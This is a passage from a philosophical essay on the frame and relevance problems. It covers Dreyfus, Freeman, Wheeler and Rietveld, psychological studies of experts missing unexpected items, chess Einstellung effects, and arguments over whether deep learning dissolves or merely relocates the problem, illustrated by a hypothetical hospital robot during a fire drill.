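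Dreyfus's main example is a teacher in a classroom who has learned to ignore most of what is in the room. She attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard but not to those on the desks, and takes for granted that writing on the board won't affect the windows. If the room gets too warm, the windows "solicit us to open them", by which Dreyfus means that she feels drawn to open them without first going through a list of things that might have changed. More generally, he says people respond to a change in their situation "only if in the past it has turned out to be significant". When they sense a significant change, they treat everything else as unchanged, except what their familiarity with the world suggests they should check.

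This is an attractive description of what the law of inertia is meant to capture. The teacher acts as though things stay the same by default, without having a rule for this, and her exceptions come from years in classrooms.

Dreyfus admits that the frame problem "reasserts itself" when a person has to switch from one context to another. His answer draws on Merleau-Ponty's remarks about the edge of the visual field. Someone facing the front of a house already feels some pull to go round and see the back. Dreyfus argues that familiar situations that have been relevant in the past similarly remain on the horizon of a person's experience while she is absorbed in a task, and can draw her attention away from it. A teacher in the middle of a lesson might be open in this way to a fight in the corridor or a child who looks ill.

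The hardest case is that of a handicapper, who assesses racehorses for betting. He can usually consider only a horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, a common wild flower, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. Dreyfus says that handicappers can recognise the relevance of such facts when they come across them. Since anything may be relevant to anything else, this ability "seems magical". He argues that it stops being a mystery once we see people as copers whose brains have changed as they learned their way around the world.

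That answer explains why a handicapper might react at once to a limping horse, something he has seen many times, but it doesn't obviously explain how he sees the importance of an allergy he has never had to consider. In a longer version of the paper, a handicapper who meets an unfamiliar anomaly has to step back from absorbed coping and think. This is more realistic, but it leaves the hardest cases to deliberate thought, where he again has to find the few relevant facts among everything he knows. He also has to notice the anomaly before he can step back.

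### Freeman's rabbits

Even if Dreyfus describes noticing correctly, his description doesn't explain how a physical system could do it. Wheeler supports this objection with an argument from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that scientists have no good reason to abandon a troubled theory until a plausible rival can solve its problems or show why they don't arise. Cognitive scientists should therefore ask for a mechanism before they give up on representations.

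Dreyfus found a candidate in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they smelled things. According to Freeman, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Connections between neurons in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smells, then grow stronger to the extent that the food satisfied its need. When the rabbit later meets a similar smell in a similar state, the whole bulb becomes active and settles into a pattern, which Freeman calls an attractor. Dreyfus compares the process to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a container wherever it starts. The starting points that lead to the same attractor form its basin, and the basins together form a landscape.

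Two features of the model matter for relevance. First, Freeman ties the pattern to what the smell means for the animal, and he reports that the pattern for an odour stays constant for only a few days, even when the odour and the experimental conditions don't change. Second, learning one new odour shifts the patterns for all the others. In Freeman's model, a new experience slightly alters how the rabbit will respond to everything it already knows, whereas a programmer can add a fact about carrots to a symbolic database without changing any other entry.

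The model also allows for changes of context. The landscape collapses and forms again with each sniff, so the animal does not get stuck in one pattern. Dreyfus suggests that a shift of attention does the same for people, and that nearby attractors may correspond to the familiar situations on the horizon. Freeman measured rabbits, though, and the step from a rabbit's sniff to a teacher's attention is speculation, which Dreyfus acknowledges with the phrase "might well be correlated".

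In a note, Dreyfus adds an idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents train on reward. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses movements and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. If $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate in situation $s$, the system can compare its estimates before and after each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

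As before, $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. When things go as expected, $\delta_t$ is close to zero. Suppose a rabbit is running towards a carrot and $V$ is 0.9. The rabbit then finds that it can't get at the carrot where it lies, and $V$ drops to 0.2. It has received no reward yet, so with $\gamma$ close to 1, $\delta_t$ is about −0.7. Dreyfus proposes that a sudden fall like this prompts the olfactory bulb to switch to another attractor, and the rabbit drags the carrot away instead of trying to eat it there.

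This is the most concrete account of noticing in his paper, and engineers could build it, since many learned agents compute $\delta_t$ during training. It would catch many changes that spoil the agent's progress, including some that the agent has never met. But it depends on what the critic has learned to take into account. If the hospital robot had a critic, the critic would have learned from every day of training to associate an open door with successful deliveries, but it would have learned no association for the flashing beacon. During the drill, $V$ at the doorway would therefore be as high as on any other morning, and $\delta_t$ would stay near zero. The robot would then complete its delivery and collect its reward, so no later fall in $V$ would correct it.

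Dreyfus also has the rabbit switch to another action it has already learned. A rabbit that had never dragged anything would know that its approach was failing, and might weigh the problem, but would have no better approach to switch to.

### Changes that never mattered before

The classroom and racetrack examples are in tension. Dreyfus's general principle is that people respond to a change only if such changes have proved significant before, yet the handicapper recognises the relevance of facts that may never have affected a race he bet on. If the principle is right, it isn't clear how a person could respond to a wholly new kind of change.

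Dreyfus could reply that the principle is about kinds of change. The handicapper has seen sick horses lose, so a horse with an allergy belongs to a familiar kind. That seems right for allergies. But almost any change resembles some earlier one that mattered if we describe both loosely enough, and no two changes are exactly alike. To make the principle definite, Dreyfus would have to explain which resemblances people respond to and why. Goodman's puzzle about grue raised the same question about predictions, and experience alone did not answer it.

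He could also say that people notice a new kind of change when it disturbs what they are doing. This covers the puncture and the carrot. It also fits well with his account of learning, in which an unsatisfactory response leads the learner to make finer distinctions between situations. A new kind of significance can enter a person's world this way, but only after something has gone wrong.

The remaining cases are changes that neither resemble a familiar danger nor disturb the activity in time. Suppose the heater in Dreyfus's classroom starts to leak carbon monoxide, which is poisonous and has no smell. No one feels drawn to open the windows. The teacher may get a headache, but she has had headaches before and blames a long day. She might do better if she had read about carbon monoxide, and better still with an alarm on the wall. In both cases she would be relying on what other people learned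 from earlier accidents. So "in the past" should probably include other people's pasts. This fits Dreyfus's account, which includes culture among the things that shape significance.

With that amendment, the account seems plausible as a description of people. It explains why they quickly notice familiar kinds of trouble while doing something else, and it predicts that they will sometimes miss new kinds. Evidence about experts can test this prediction. The account is less satisfactory as a solution to the relevance problem, because it makes noticing something depend on the same sort of thing having mattered before. The hospital robot's history consists of several months of mornings without an alarm, so on this account it has no basis for noticing one.

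### Acting within a context and adapting to a new one

Wheeler divides the frame problem in two. The within-context problem is to explain how a purely mechanical system can act appropriately and fluidly inside one kind of situation. The between-context problem is to explain how it can do so when it may have to adapt to an open-ended range of new situations. Dreyfus's horizon addresses only part of the between-context problem, because it consists of situations that have already been relevant.

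Wheeler thinks simple mechanisms can solve the within-context problem, and gives the example of a female cricket, which finds a mate by walking towards the male's song. Barbara Webb built a robot to model how the cricket does this. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, so she can reach the male by turning to that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect her eardrums to her leg movements. Their activity dies away at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with the wrong rhythm doesn't affect where she walks.

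The female cricket's mechanism works only for the song, so she doesn't have to decide which of many sounds is relevant. Wheeler describes the mechanism as bringing its context with it, because the context is part of how it works and the cricket never has to represent it. Like a smoke detector, and unlike Dennett's R2D1, she ignores almost everything without examining it first.

But this insensitivity becomes a problem when conditions change. The mechanism responds to a rhythm, so a loudspeaker that reproduced it would attract the female just as a male does. The mechanism worked where crickets evolved because only males there produced the rhythm. Wheeler accepts that no collection of such special-purpose mechanisms seems able to solve the between-context problem.

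To explain open-ended adaptation to new contexts, Wheeler looks to networks that can reorganise themselves. In a GasNet, a type of artificial neural network, the units send signals along connections but can also release a simulated gas, which spreads to nearby units and changes how they respond to signals. Signals can in turn trigger the release of gas, so the contribution of each part depends on many others and may change radically over time. Wheeler, following the philosopher Andy Clark, calls this continuous reciprocal causation and proposes that it may be the basis of such adaptation. He considers Freeman's rabbits another example.

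Wheeler himself calls the evidence "far from decisive". Researchers had evolved GasNets to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, which are much simpler than open-ended adaptation. His reasoning also has a gap, because a network that can reorganise itself in many ways must still do so at the right moment and in a way that suits the new context. Wheeler says that selection or learning would tune it to do this, but they can only tune it on contexts that have already occurred. The flexibility he describes may be necessary for dealing with new situations, but it doesn't explain how a system detects that it is in one.

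Erik Rietveld, in *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, rejects the division. A female cricket that is about to starve, or has a predator approaching, should not walk towards a singing male. Whether his song is really relevant therefore depends on her whole situation, and an agent sensitive only to the narrow context of mating is not sensitive to relevance at all.

Rietveld supports this with a neurological condition called utilisation behaviour, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes or connected regions. Patients pick up and use familiar objects for no reason. One may put on a pair of glasses although his eyes are fine, or start to undress on seeing a bed in someone else's house. Their actions are technically correct, but they perform them even when told not to, and without distress. Neurologists commonly explain the condition as an imbalance between two brain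 systems. The damage weakens a system that generates action from the person's own goals, so it no longer restrains another that responds to objects. Rietveld adds that the damaged system probably also helps to prepare the senses for what the person currently needs. Freeman calls this preparation preafference. Dreyfus, who otherwise relies on Freeman, suspected that the idea was a mistake.

Wheeler could try to save his division by widening the context to include whose bed it is. Rietveld replies that Wheeler would then also have to include whether the person is tired, whether she needs the toilet and whether the building is on fire. The narrow context would eventually become the whole situation.

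Rietveld is right about what makes an action appropriate, but his patients also show that a person can move skilfully without sensing when the movement is appropriate. He says that this happens only in illness and that healthy people combine the two abilities seamlessly, which may be a good reason to drop the distinction in psychology. But engineering still needs it, because an engineer can easily build a machine that has the first ability without the second. The hospital robot in the fire drill behaves rather like the patient beside the bed. It moves correctly on the wrong occasion and has no internal signal that something is wrong.

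### Bodies and representations

Dreyfus concludes that every kind of representation is part of the problem, and that a solution has to begin with coping that involves none. Wheeler's counterexample is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built to reach a light while avoiding obstacles. Its visual system is partly modelled on a fly's eye. The robot detects obstacles only through its own motion, so it cannot detect them when it stands still. During each movement it builds a temporary map of the directions in which obstacles lie, combines this with the direction of the light, and picks its next heading. The map is a representation, but it contains only directions to avoid, relative to the robot's position, so the robot does not have to select the relevant facts from a stock of neutral ones.

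Salay argues that Dreyfus's conclusion does not follow from his argument. She says the argument counts against disembodied systems, which assign meanings to things in advance and then have to determine how those meanings apply. It does not show that an embodied system, whose meanings arise from its continuing interaction with its surroundings, must do without representations. Thinking develops out of coping, but it could involve representations even if the coping beneath it involves none. Dancing likewise develops out of movement, and a dance can follow a piece of music although movement in general does not. Salay adds that Freeman's recordings are evidence against fixed internal symbols for odours, but not against other kinds of representation.

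This objection succeeds, and it matters for learned agents. A neural network's internal activity encodes its inputs, so the network has representations in a broad sense. Salay cites the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, who even locates an agent's representations in its network's weights together with its body and its way of interacting with the world. An argument against sentences in a database doesn't automatically apply to representations of these kinds.

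Salay's positive proposal is weaker. She suggests testing whether a theory is embodied enough by asking whether the frame problem can be stated in its terms. By this test, embodied systems avoid the problem by definition. Yet a robot with wheels, cameras and constant feedback from its surroundings can still block a corridor during an evacuation, and we would have to explain why it did not notice.

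Dreyfus's own view of embodiment was more demanding. He argued that people respond to what matters given their needs, their size, their ways of moving and their culture. He concluded that a machine acting intelligently in the human world would need a model of a body very much like ours, with desires, pleasures and pains, and he thought nobody had a chance of building one. This requirement was too strong for skill, since agents with nothing like a human body now do a great deal of skilled work. It is more persuasive as a requirement for noticing what matters in an unfamiliar situation. People in a hospital corridor give way to a bed partly because they know what it is to be ill or afraid, even if they have never seen that particular emergency before.

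The debate has since moved on to neural networks, which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were already discussing in the 1980s. Their *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* set out two opposed visions of the computer. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that deep learning avoids the problems of written rules but reduces context to calculated closeness in a mathematical space, and that the system doesn't care about anything. It is hard to say what caring would add to a hospital delivery robot. At a minimum, delaying a patient's bed would have to count as bad for the robot in some way. An engineer could add a penalty for obstructing staff to the robot's reward, but would have to anticipate the problem first.

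## Whether people notice the limits of their own skill

Psychologists have run many experiments relevant to Dreyfus's prediction that skilled people quickly notice familiar kinds of trouble but sometimes miss new ones. In most of these experiments, researchers give experts a task they are good at and add something the experts have no reason to expect.

### Gorillas in lung scans

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In one demonstration, people watch a film and count how often a team passes a basketball. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

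*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a similar experiment that Drew, Võ and Wolfe ran on radiologists in 2013, along with later ones. The 24 radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules (abnormal growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training also missed it. In a later online survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray.

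A gorilla in a scan has no bearing on whether the patient has nodules, so a radiologist who misses it is arguably doing what Dennett wanted a robot to do, which is to ignore what is irrelevant to the task. In a more worrying experiment, 50 radiologists marked lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes, and experience made no apparent difference.

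This counts against Dreyfus more than the gorilla does. Radiologists know that a breast mass matters, so on his account it should have been on the horizon of their experience, where it could draw their attention away from the nodules. Its position outside the chest wall, where nobody looks for lung nodules, may explain why it didn't. What people notice depends heavily on what they are looking for. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

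### Whether expertise helps

Experts could be more likely to notice things outside the task, because they find the task easier and should have more attention left over, or less likely, because they have learned what to ignore. The results are mixed.

| Unexpected item | Experts who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on the dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | 50 of 75 police officers | 42 of 100 police trainees |
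| Disconnected oxygen supply in a film of a resuscitation | 13 of 43 resuscitation experts | 11 of 56 people with basic or no training |
| Patient's head movements in a film of an operation | 13 of 31 anaesthesiologists | 38 of 46 medical students |
| Small gorilla at the edge of a fingerprint | 6 of 20 fingerprint analysts | 4 of 20 novices |
| Large gorilla across a fingerprint | 2 of 20 fingerprint analysts | 9 of 20 novices |

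Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 samples totalling 1,153 people. On average, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item. Experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 2.28, so the true effect could be a moderate advantage or a slight disadvantage. Experts did not do notably better when the item belonged to their own field, such as a gun for police officers. Dreyfus's account suggests they should have, although 14 mostly small samples can't settle this.

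In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched. They blended a large gorilla into one print as thickened ridges, which look like the effect of extra pressure. Analysts learn to disregard differences in pressure, because pressure varies each time a finger touches a surface. The analysts were right about 93% of the pairs, against 69% for novices, and spent about twice as long on the pair with the gorilla, yet fewer analysts than novices saw it. Robson and Tangen conclude that the analysts missed it because of their expertise.

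The groups were small, and the difference is not significant if we count only people who mentioned the gorilla before the researchers asked about it. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (2021), in which fingerprint examiners searched efficiently for useful features but not for less useful ones. The analysts learned in training to ignore pressure, much as the hospital robot learned to ignore a flashing light. If pressure became important, a beginner might notice before they did.

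### What happens when people miss something

A person who doesn't report a gorilla may have failed to register it, to weigh it or to respond. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five online experiments, with 25,000 participants in total, on how much people take in without reporting it. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of these people, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

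If each of them either knew the answer or guessed, about 27% knew it (solving $p + (1-p)/2 = 0.636$ for $p$, the proportion who knew). Most of them may instead have had a faint impression of the line. Either way, the line had affected at least some people who denied noticing it.

Nartker and colleagues also found that people are cautious about saying yes. In the last experiment, 71% reported something unusual when there was an extra item and 7% did so when there wasn't. Signal detection theory, which treats a "yes" as an impression strong enough to pass a threshold, measures this caution as

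$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $H$ and $F$ are the proportions who said yes with and without the item, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. A value of zero would mean no preference for either answer. Here $c$ was 0.45, so people tended to say no unless their impression was fairly strong. Some apparent blindness is therefore a failure to respond. These were volunteers looking at simple shapes, however, and radiologists may differ.

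Surgeons show a similar gap. In an experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and an optic nerve hanging into the sinus. Only four said they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 said they had seen the screw or the nerve when the researchers asked about them specifically. The specific question may have prompted a few false answers. If it didn't, about nine people noticed something wrong but didn't think it worth mentioning, which looks more like misjudging its importance than missing it. A display that outlined the anatomy made steering more accurate for 15 of the participants, but only one of them noticed either item, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary view.

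### The familiar solution in chess

Nobody had asked the experts in those experiments to look for anything beyond their task, but chess players can miss a better solution even when they are searching for one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, studied the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. They gave 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest. The familiar way, a "smothered mate" that young players learn early, took five moves, while the less familiar one took three.

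Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, which took three moves, as did half of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters found it, though they were far stronger than the average club player. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it.

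Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players only the altered position, which let them measure how much the familiar solution had impaired the experts' performance. It had lowered their performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker. A second experiment gave the same estimate, using 36 other experts and four positions that came from more ordinary play and were harder to dismiss. Masters found 69% of the best moves when a familiar good move was available, while players three standard deviations weaker found 66% when it wasn't.

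The strongest players resisted the effect best, which seems to favour Dreyfus. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that these players had met the rarer pattern more often and so remembered it sooner. That explanation fits Dreyfus's principle that people respond to what has proved significant before, but it is not evidence of a separate ability to notice what is new.

Their last experiment comes closest to testing a relevance shift. Twelve specialists in a particular line of play saw three positions. A standard plan works in the first. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square, which spoils the plan, and all twelve rejected it. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but other differences, chiefly the position of a knight, make the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven did. Most had considered the plan and dismissed it. They could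 all see the knight, so they most likely misjudged its importance and kept treating the bishop as decisive when it no longer was.

Experts are much better at noticing that a familiar move is bad than at noticing that a better one exists. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it. We would expect this if, as Merleau-Ponty held, people feel a tension when they are doing badly by their usual standard, because a familiar move that still wins would produce no tension.

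Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that the players' eyes kept returning to information that suited their first idea while they believed they were looking for alternatives. This is awkward for phenomenology, which relies on how activity seems to the person doing it. Twelve other experts who had seen both solutions to the first problem also underestimated the effect. They guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter solution, but none had.

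### When to trust an intuition

Good evidence also supports the quick sensitivity that Dreyfus described. Strong chess players look more at the pieces that matter for the best move than intermediate players do, and the difference appears within their first five fixations, according to *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and identified a range of signs, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of those in adults.

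The nurses appear in Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Gary Klein had spent his studying experts who decide well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an intuition:

- The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable signs of what is going on or what will happen.
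- The person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

Nurses and fire commanders usually meet both conditions. Someone predicting the price of a single share doesn't meet the first, because the price already reflects any useful public information. A fire commander may not meet the second in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients would soon develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

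Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, since a baseless intuition can feel just like a sound one. Kahneman and Klein distinguish between noticing anomalies in the world and judging where one's intuitions come from. Experts can be very good at noticing anomalies. Some physicians, for example, realise when a case fits no familiar category. But people are not good at judging the source of their intuitions, so experts often can't tell where their expertise ends. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging a company's prospects and wrongly suppose that this skill extends to judging whether its shares are cheap.

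Klein regards the ability to recognise a novel challenge as one sign of authentic expertise. If we make that part of the definition, real experts know their limits by definition, and we still need to find out which experienced people are real experts. Kahneman and Klein name weather forecasters and engineers among the professions that seem to appreciate their limits. People in these professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, and they know of colleagues who understand neighbouring problems better.

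Doctors' gut feelings show both the value and the limits of this sensitivity. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, 155 Spanish general practitioners recorded their feelings about 1,487 patients. They felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations, and were more likely to investigate when they did. They had felt alarm about 59% of the patients who were found to have cancer by the two-month follow-up. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 22%, so the feeling was informative, but it was absent in about four in ten cancer cases. Doctors felt it more often about older patients and those with a known symptom of cancer, so it was at least partly a response to familiar signs.

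When what is relevant in a situation changes, old cues may stop being valid, or new ones may appear that the expert has had no chance to learn. Either change can remove one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions while the expert feels as confident as before. They therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history in it, which someone else may be able to do better than the expert.

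### Comparing people with machines

This evidence weakens the idea that people sense trouble and machines don't. The radiologists who missed the breast mass had human bodies, years of practice and presumably some concern for patients, so these things don't guarantee that a person will notice trouble, even if they help.

McDermott remarked that people err too, and their errors are not spread evenly over easy and hard cases. The candidate masters all found the three-move mate when it was the only mate available, and all missed it when there was also a familiar solution. So the tendency to fail where an old habit still seems to work is not unique to machines.

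But the experimenters designed these situations to make people miss things, so we can't infer from the results that machines fail as often as people. Robson and Tangen, for example, adjusted their gorillas until about half the participants in a pilot study noticed them. The percentages depend heavily on such choices and don't measure how often experts miss something important in ordinary work. A fair comparison would need people and machines to face the same changes in the same task.

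Machines can fail for different reasons than people do. A radiologist usually misses something because her attention is elsewhere, and a colleague can often correct this by telling her what to look for. If the hospital robot's network has learned to discard the beacon's light, pointing its camera at the beacon won't help. Hults and colleagues suggest having a second person with different expectations review the same case. This is promising because two people with different tasks tend to miss different things, whereas a second robot running the same policy would go through the same doorway.

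## Two arguments about deep learning and the frame problem

Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, may have dissolved the frame problem or only moved it. The hospital robot's ordinary mornings support the first view, and the fire drill supports the second. Both views are about the relevance problem, because the logical frame problem concerns written formulas and the robot has none.

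### The argument for dissolution

1. The relevance problem arises when a system has to use rules to select among symbols that mean the same thing in every context.
2. A trained network does no such selecting, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) already determine what affects its output.
3. Language models respond to what is relevant over a very wide range of contexts.
4. So the problem is gone.

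The idea is older than language models. The philosophers Horgan and Tienson suggested that treating a neural network as a dynamical system, whose state changes over time according to mathematical laws, might lead to a new kind of solution to problems like the frame problem. *The Metaphysics We Train*, which rejects the argument, describes a current version based on attention, the mechanism language models use to pick out relevant words.

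Samuels, in *Classical Computational Models*, explains the kind of system that, according to the argument, gives rise to the frame problem. Such a system manipulates symbols by their form alone, as children do in long division. The steps they follow apply to the written numerals, so they would need different steps for Roman numerals. Similarly, a program that stores the sentence "the door is open" treats it the same way during a drill as on any other morning, unless a further rule covers the alarm. The need for such further rules starts the regress of rules about relevance.

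Such systems do face the relevance problem, but the argument needs the stronger claim that only such systems face it. Wheeler defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to what is relevant in a context, and this definition doesn't mention symbols. A network avoids the regress, but it still has to respond to the right things, and avoiding the regress doesn't prove that it will.

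Attention shows what it means for a network to do without rules of selection. For the word it is working on, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, $q$. For each word $j$ in the text it computes another list, called a key, $k_j$. It then scores each word and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

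Here $d$ is the length of the lists, and $\alpha_j$ is how much word $j$ contributes to the next stage. Suppose a model is processing a report about a corridor, and the words "alarm", "door" and "green" score 3, 1 and 0. Their shares are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the queries and keys depend on the surrounding text, the same model could give "green" the largest share in a letter about choosing paint, without anyone having to write a rule for which words matter in each setting.

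Dreyfus and Dreyfus described other evidence that networks don't just contain hidden context-free symbols. Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network on family relationships, which people think about in terms of features such as generation and nationality. Some of its units roughly matched these features, but most matched nothing that people have a word for. Even when a unit matched one feature, its activity varied with others. Dreyfus and Dreyfus added that if Hinton taught such a network one more association, he would have to reinterpret at least some of the units.

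So the second premise is largely right. It is misleading only if it suggests that the weights contain a fixed list of relevant things. The weights fix a method for picking out what matters in a context, and this method may work badly in contexts unlike those in training.

Attention also doesn't ignore things in the way Dennett wanted, since the network scores every word before giving most of them very little weight. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) find a form of the frame problem in a language model's output. To predict one word or part of a word, the model computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 items. Dennett's R2D1 ran out of time compiling a similar list, but the model finishes because its list has a fixed length and each entry needs only some arithmetic. Speed is therefore not a serious difficulty here, though the model can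 still give the wrong word the highest probability.

Language models are the best evidence that deep learning dissolves the frame problem. A person can ask one about a soup recipe, a lease and a fault in a computer program within a few minutes, and the answers will usually be relevant, although nobody wrote rules for switching between these subjects. No symbolic program came close to this. Some difficulties remain, and *ProRAC* (2025) relates language models' errors about the results of actions to the frame and qualification problems.

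A written question also leaves the model less to work out, because its writer has already chosen what to mention. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to models as a text prompt. Mentioning a flashing beacon in such a prompt suggests that the beacon may matter, whereas a camera image shows the beacon along with everything else in the corridor.

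The argument shows that a machine can respond to what is relevant in a great many contexts without rules for doing so, which is a large part of what Dreyfus thought symbolic AI could never achieve. But it doesn't show that the frame problem is solved, because handling a very wide range of contexts is not the same as handling an open-ended one.

### What counts as the same type

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus raised this doubt in 1988, when neural networks were just becoming popular again. They were sympathetic to networks, which they thought might show that people can act intelligently without a theory of the world. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn how they behave without learning any principles of physics. But they warned that the difficulty with common sense that had stopped symbolic AI "may be looming on the neural net horizon".

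Everyone agrees that a useful network must generalise, meaning that after learning to give a certain output for some inputs, it should give the same output for further inputs of the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked what counts as the same type. The designer has a definition in mind and considers the network successful when its outputs fit that definition. When an output is surprising, the designer says that the network has failed to generalise, but one could equally say that the network was using a different definition all along and that the difference has only now become apparent.

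They compare this to intelligence tests that ask how a sequence continues. After 1, 2, 4, most people say 8, because each number is double the last. But 7 is also defensible, because the differences could be 1, 2 and 3. People mostly agree on the expected answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable, which a network might lack.

Nunes and Antunes discuss a more extreme case, invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. The operation "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition rather than quus. The puzzle resembles Goodman's about grue, but it concerns what someone following a rule was doing in the past.

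Once a network's weights stop changing, they determine an output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. If the network gives 5 for 60 + 3 today, it would have given 5 yesterday. The Dreyfuses' second description is therefore more accurate, at least if "definition" means only a pattern of outputs. Nothing inside the network breaks when it receives the surprising input, so the network may contain no sign of failure. But an engineer who had thought to try 60 + 3 could have found the problem before anyone used the network.

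Dreyfus and Dreyfus considered a reply from network designers, who can restrict a network to learning only certain generalisations, called its hypothesis space. A few examples may fit several of these generalisations, but enough examples will leave only one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus answered that this works for toy problems, where everyone knows what a reasonable generalisation is, but that in ordinary life much of intelligence consists in generalising in a way that suits the context. A restricted network, they argued, would show the intelligence its designer had built in for one context and would lack the common sense to adapt to others.

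The designers' reply has a further weakness, because the variety of the examples matters as well as their number. A million mornings without an alarm won't settle which rule the hospital robot should learn about open doors, but a single drill would.

The Dreyfuses concluded that a network might need the human brain's size, architecture and initial connections to share people's sense of which generalisations are appropriate. To learn humanlike associations from its own experience, they argued, it would also need a body and desires like people's, which Hubert Dreyfus required of any machine acting in the human world. Language models are evidence against the stronger reading of this argument, because they often generalise in ways people find reasonable despite having neither a body nor hunger. This is plausibly because people with bodies wrote their training text, so it reflects much of what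 such people find important. But writers tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, so models may have less to learn from about those things.

### The tank story

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later illustrated their point with a story about the US army in a 1992 paper, which *Detecting Tanks* (2015) quotes. The army wanted a network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers trained one on photographs of a wood with and without tanks, and it also did well on photographs they had kept back from training. Then they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network couldn't tell which ones contained tanks. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

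Nobody has established where this story comes from. The 1992 paper calls it a legend, but a book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year does not. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about whose tanks they were, whether the scenes with tanks or the empty ones were sunny, and how the mistake was discovered. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that the story came from him. He said that about half a century earlier, he had suggested from the audience at a talk that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

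No record shows that anyone confirmed his suggestion. Researchers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but their published paper mentions no such failure, and an earlier report from the project describes a step that removes overall brightness from the images. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the incident probably never happened.

The story still works as a thought experiment, though it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. It differs from the fire drill in that brightness had been a reliable sign of a tank and stops being one, whereas in the drill a light that had never made any difference starts to matter. In both cases, the network carries on as before.

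### The argument for relocation

1. A network treats as relevant whatever helped to reduce its loss in training, or to raise its reward.
2. What is relevant can change while the network stays the same.
3. To keep acting as its designers intended, the system then needs some way to recognise the change.
4. Ordinary training supplies none.
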